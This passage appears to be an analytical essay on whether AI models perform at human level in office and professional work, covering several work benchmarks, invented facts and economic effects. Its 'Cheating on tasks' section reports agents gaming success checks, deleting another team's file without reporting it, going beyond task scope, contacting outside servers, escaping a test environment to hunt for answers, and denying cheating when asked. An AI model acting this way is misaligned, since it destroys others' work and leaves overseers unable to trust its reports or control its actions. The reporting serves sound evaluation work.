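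In one task, the agent had to evaluate other models in a pilot experiment, a small trial before a larger study. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text those models could produce, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do, whereas a researcher who saw so many would normally suspect the set-up.

The mistake could easily have misled a reader. Suppose a model would have answered 80% of the questions correctly with a high enough limit. If the limit cut off a random 22% of its runs, its measured score would be 62% (0.80 × 0.78), making it look much weaker than it is. Correcting the limit takes only a small change to the code. Astra's more serious failure was misreading the result, which showed poor research judgement.

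In November, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on real Epoch AI tasks. None met the employee standard, although Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capabilities.

This is some of the best evidence against the claim that models can already do skilled office work unaided, but it comes from one small organisation, which wrote the requirements itself. Hong and colleagues say that people would have rejected or revised all of the October results if an employee had submitted them, but employees' drafts often need revision too. A fairer comparison would be to give new employees the same tasks, mark their first drafts in the same way, and measure how much help each draft needed before it was acceptable.

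The average also leaves out work that AI can already do. Epoch AI removed a task on making basic charts because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable one on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Fable 5.1 still had trouble with more elaborate graphics. Given many examples of Epoch AI's style, it made a graphic with too much information to read easily, while a staff designer made a clean, simple chart.

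### Professional and freelance work

OpenAI's 2025 GDPval test covered a wider range of occupations, comparing AI with experienced professionals on tasks from their own fields. Other experts graded the results without knowing which came from AI, spending about an hour on each question. The professionals won narrowly, with large differences between industries, according to One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*. Most of AI's losses came from poor formatting or not following the instructions exactly. The article said the next generation of models should beat the experts on average, but cautioned that the test measured individual tasks, while a job consists of many.

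Results on whole freelance projects were far worse at the time. The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 projects from 23 fields. A project counts as automated if evaluators judge the AI's work to be at least as good as the freelancer's. According to a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, the best agent in 2025 automated 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 automated 1.7%. About 46% of the failures were below professional standard and another 36% were incomplete or malformed. These percentages are a poor guide to the models of late 2026. But models of the same period nearly matched professionals on GDPval, and the contrast shows how much harder it is to deliver a finished project than to do one well-defined piece of it.

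*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) compared models in November using a newer test, GDPx. Kan and colleagues worked with 14 specialist partners to create 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance, chip design and AI self-improvement. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, despite doing badly at software engineering, but ranking first among models does not show that it is at human level. Kan and colleagues deliberately left out industries such as government and real estate to focus on the fields where the best models will matter most. That is sensible for tracking progress, but it means the results cannot show whether AI outperforms people at "most economically valuable work", the standard in OpenAI's charter.

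Similar percentages from different tests of work can mean different things. AI CERTs' *MIT AI Study Signals Predictable Workplace Automation* describes a study with more than 17,000 human evaluations of AI's work on text tasks. The share of work that needed no edits rose from about 50% in mid-2024 to nearly 65% a year later. Epoch AI's 65% is the share of requirements that a model met. Every piece of work in that test still fell short, so an employer could not have used any of it without changes.

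### Invented facts

A language model can state a falsehood as fluently as a truth. It might cite an article that nobody wrote or describe a meeting that never took place. A common reply is that people also misremember, and the early trials for *Humanity's First Exam* support this reply. When Kelly and colleagues asked four people about an event that had never happened, three named a real treaty.

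The models made similar mistakes. In about 8% of their wrong answers, or less than 1% of all their answers, they accepted a false premise or gave the well-known solution to a puzzle whose details had changed. But only 12 of the 544 questions test whether a model recognises that something did not happen or does not exist, so these figures don't measure how often models invent things in general. A model that has to summarise an obscure court case from memory may invent far more.

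An invented fact is less likely to do harm if the reader gets a warning. When Anthropic's models were wrong, they expressed doubt or offered alternatives 39% of the time, compared with 14% for Google's models and 7% for OpenAI's. (A second AI judge found less hedging but ranked the three companies in the same order.) OpenAI's models were, however, right more often. Kelly and colleagues did not measure how often models hedged when they were right, and hedging helps readers decide what to check only if it is more common in wrong answers. The overstated research write-ups that Owen and Bye found also gave readers little warning.

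Many models can also make the same error. In one group of four questions about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, though they had little trouble with the other three. People can share misconceptions too, as the treaty example shows. But copies of one model all have the same training, so asking a second copy to check the first is a weaker safeguard than asking a second clerk, whose memories differ from the first clerk's. Comparing the work with the original documents is better than either.

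People misremember things too, so a single invented fact doesn't disqualify a model from human-level intelligence. But this doesn't show that models are as trustworthy as people in a given job. To test that, researchers would have to give both the same documents and the same chance to look things up, then count the false statements each made and how many came with a warning.

### Cheating on tasks

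An agent can also finish a task in a way that its user would not accept. Developers call this reward hacking when the agent exploits a flaw in how success is measured. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an everyday case in which an agent had to free up storage space that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. A simple check of the free space would have counted the task as a success.

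The example comes from tests by the security company Gray Swan, which measured cheating in 25 scenarios and repeated each variant five times. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of such tests that launched in December 2026, and a news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), give these rates:

| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
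|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

At these rates, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about eight times in 1,000 similar tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat 628 times. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated nearly eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, which was also made by Google. Frequent cheating is therefore avoidable in language models, and an employer's choice of model matters a great deal.

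The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found cheating in all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it tested in July. The models had to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into simulated computer systems. AISI counted it as cheating if a model went outside the scope of the task or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to the Chinese report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 tried to cheat most often, in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), and Claude Mythos Preview least often, in 7.8%. AISI used an AI monitor to find the cheating and warned that it may have missed some.

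In one run, a configuration error made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually wrote and ran code that contacted internet services outside AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of the models would not admit to cheating when AISI asked them. AISI cautioned that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive, and attributed much of the cheating to how developers train their models. AISI's rates are not directly comparable with Gray Swan's because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differed.

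*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the worry that the same behaviour will appear where more is at stake. There is some evidence for this. According to InternetUA, Anthropic found in August that models which learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways. In July, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

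People cheat at work too, but neither Gray Swan's figures nor AISI's include a rate for human employees. It would be hard to argue that a model that cheats in half of its runs is as dependable as an ordinary employee, but a model with a 0.8% rate could be more or less dependable than one.

### Whether a small economic effect shows limited ability

Some sceptics argue that if models were at human level, firms would be using them for a large share of their work, and output per worker would be rising fast. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a 2025 report in which only a minority of firms saw meaningful returns from AI, and call this "difficult to reconcile with claims of general intelligence". Hong and colleagues also think AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores.

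The argument assumes that firms quickly adopt whatever is useful to them, which they often don't. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electric motors because they had to rearrange their buildings and machines. A firm that wants an agent to handle insurance claims has to connect it to old databases, decide who is liable for its mistakes and change what its staff do. Kan and colleagues also say that Fable 5.2 already costs too much to be worth using for many tasks, so even a model that could do those tasks perfectly would have no effect on them.

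Individuals face fewer obstacles to using AI, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. This increase fits both explanations. People may be using AI for drafts they then have to correct, which would suggest limited ability, or their employers may not have reorganised work to take advantage of AI.

Epoch AI's experience is more informative, because slow adoption can't explain why the models failed its tests. Epoch AI, which studies AI, wanted to know whether it could automate its own work, so it gave the models the tasks directly. It began to automate basic charts once Fable 5.1 could make them well enough. For its other tasks, the main obstacle seems to have been the models' limited abilities.

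Models could have a small economic effect without being far below human level. If a model meets 65% of the requirements for a task, someone has to find and fix its mistakes. If it meets 95%, someone still has to look for mistakes, so the employer may save only a little more time. The employer saves much more time once it can stop checking. Models could therefore improve for years with little visible effect and then have a large one quite suddenly, at different times for different tasks.

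An experiment could separate slow adoption from limited ability. Researchers would recruit firms that do similar work, such as settling insurance claims, and randomly assign them to four groups. Two groups would get an older model and two a newer one. One group in each pair would also get a year of expert help to reorganise its work around the model. They would then count how many claims each firm settled correctly per employee.

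If the help raised output by 50% with either model, while the newer model on its own added only 5%, slow adoption would be the main constraint. If those figures were reversed, the main constraint would be the models' ability. If the newer model made a large difference only with the help, both would matter.

Firms could provide evidence more easily by recording what happens to AI's work after it is finished. If employees accept nearly all of it unchanged and later audits find few errors, but the firm still uses AI for only a small part of its work, the AI's ability is probably not the reason. If employees keep having to correct serious mistakes, limited ability is probably holding back its use. New companies would be especially useful to study because they have no old systems to replace. If they need about as many people as their older competitors, slow adoption becomes a much less convincing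 explanation.
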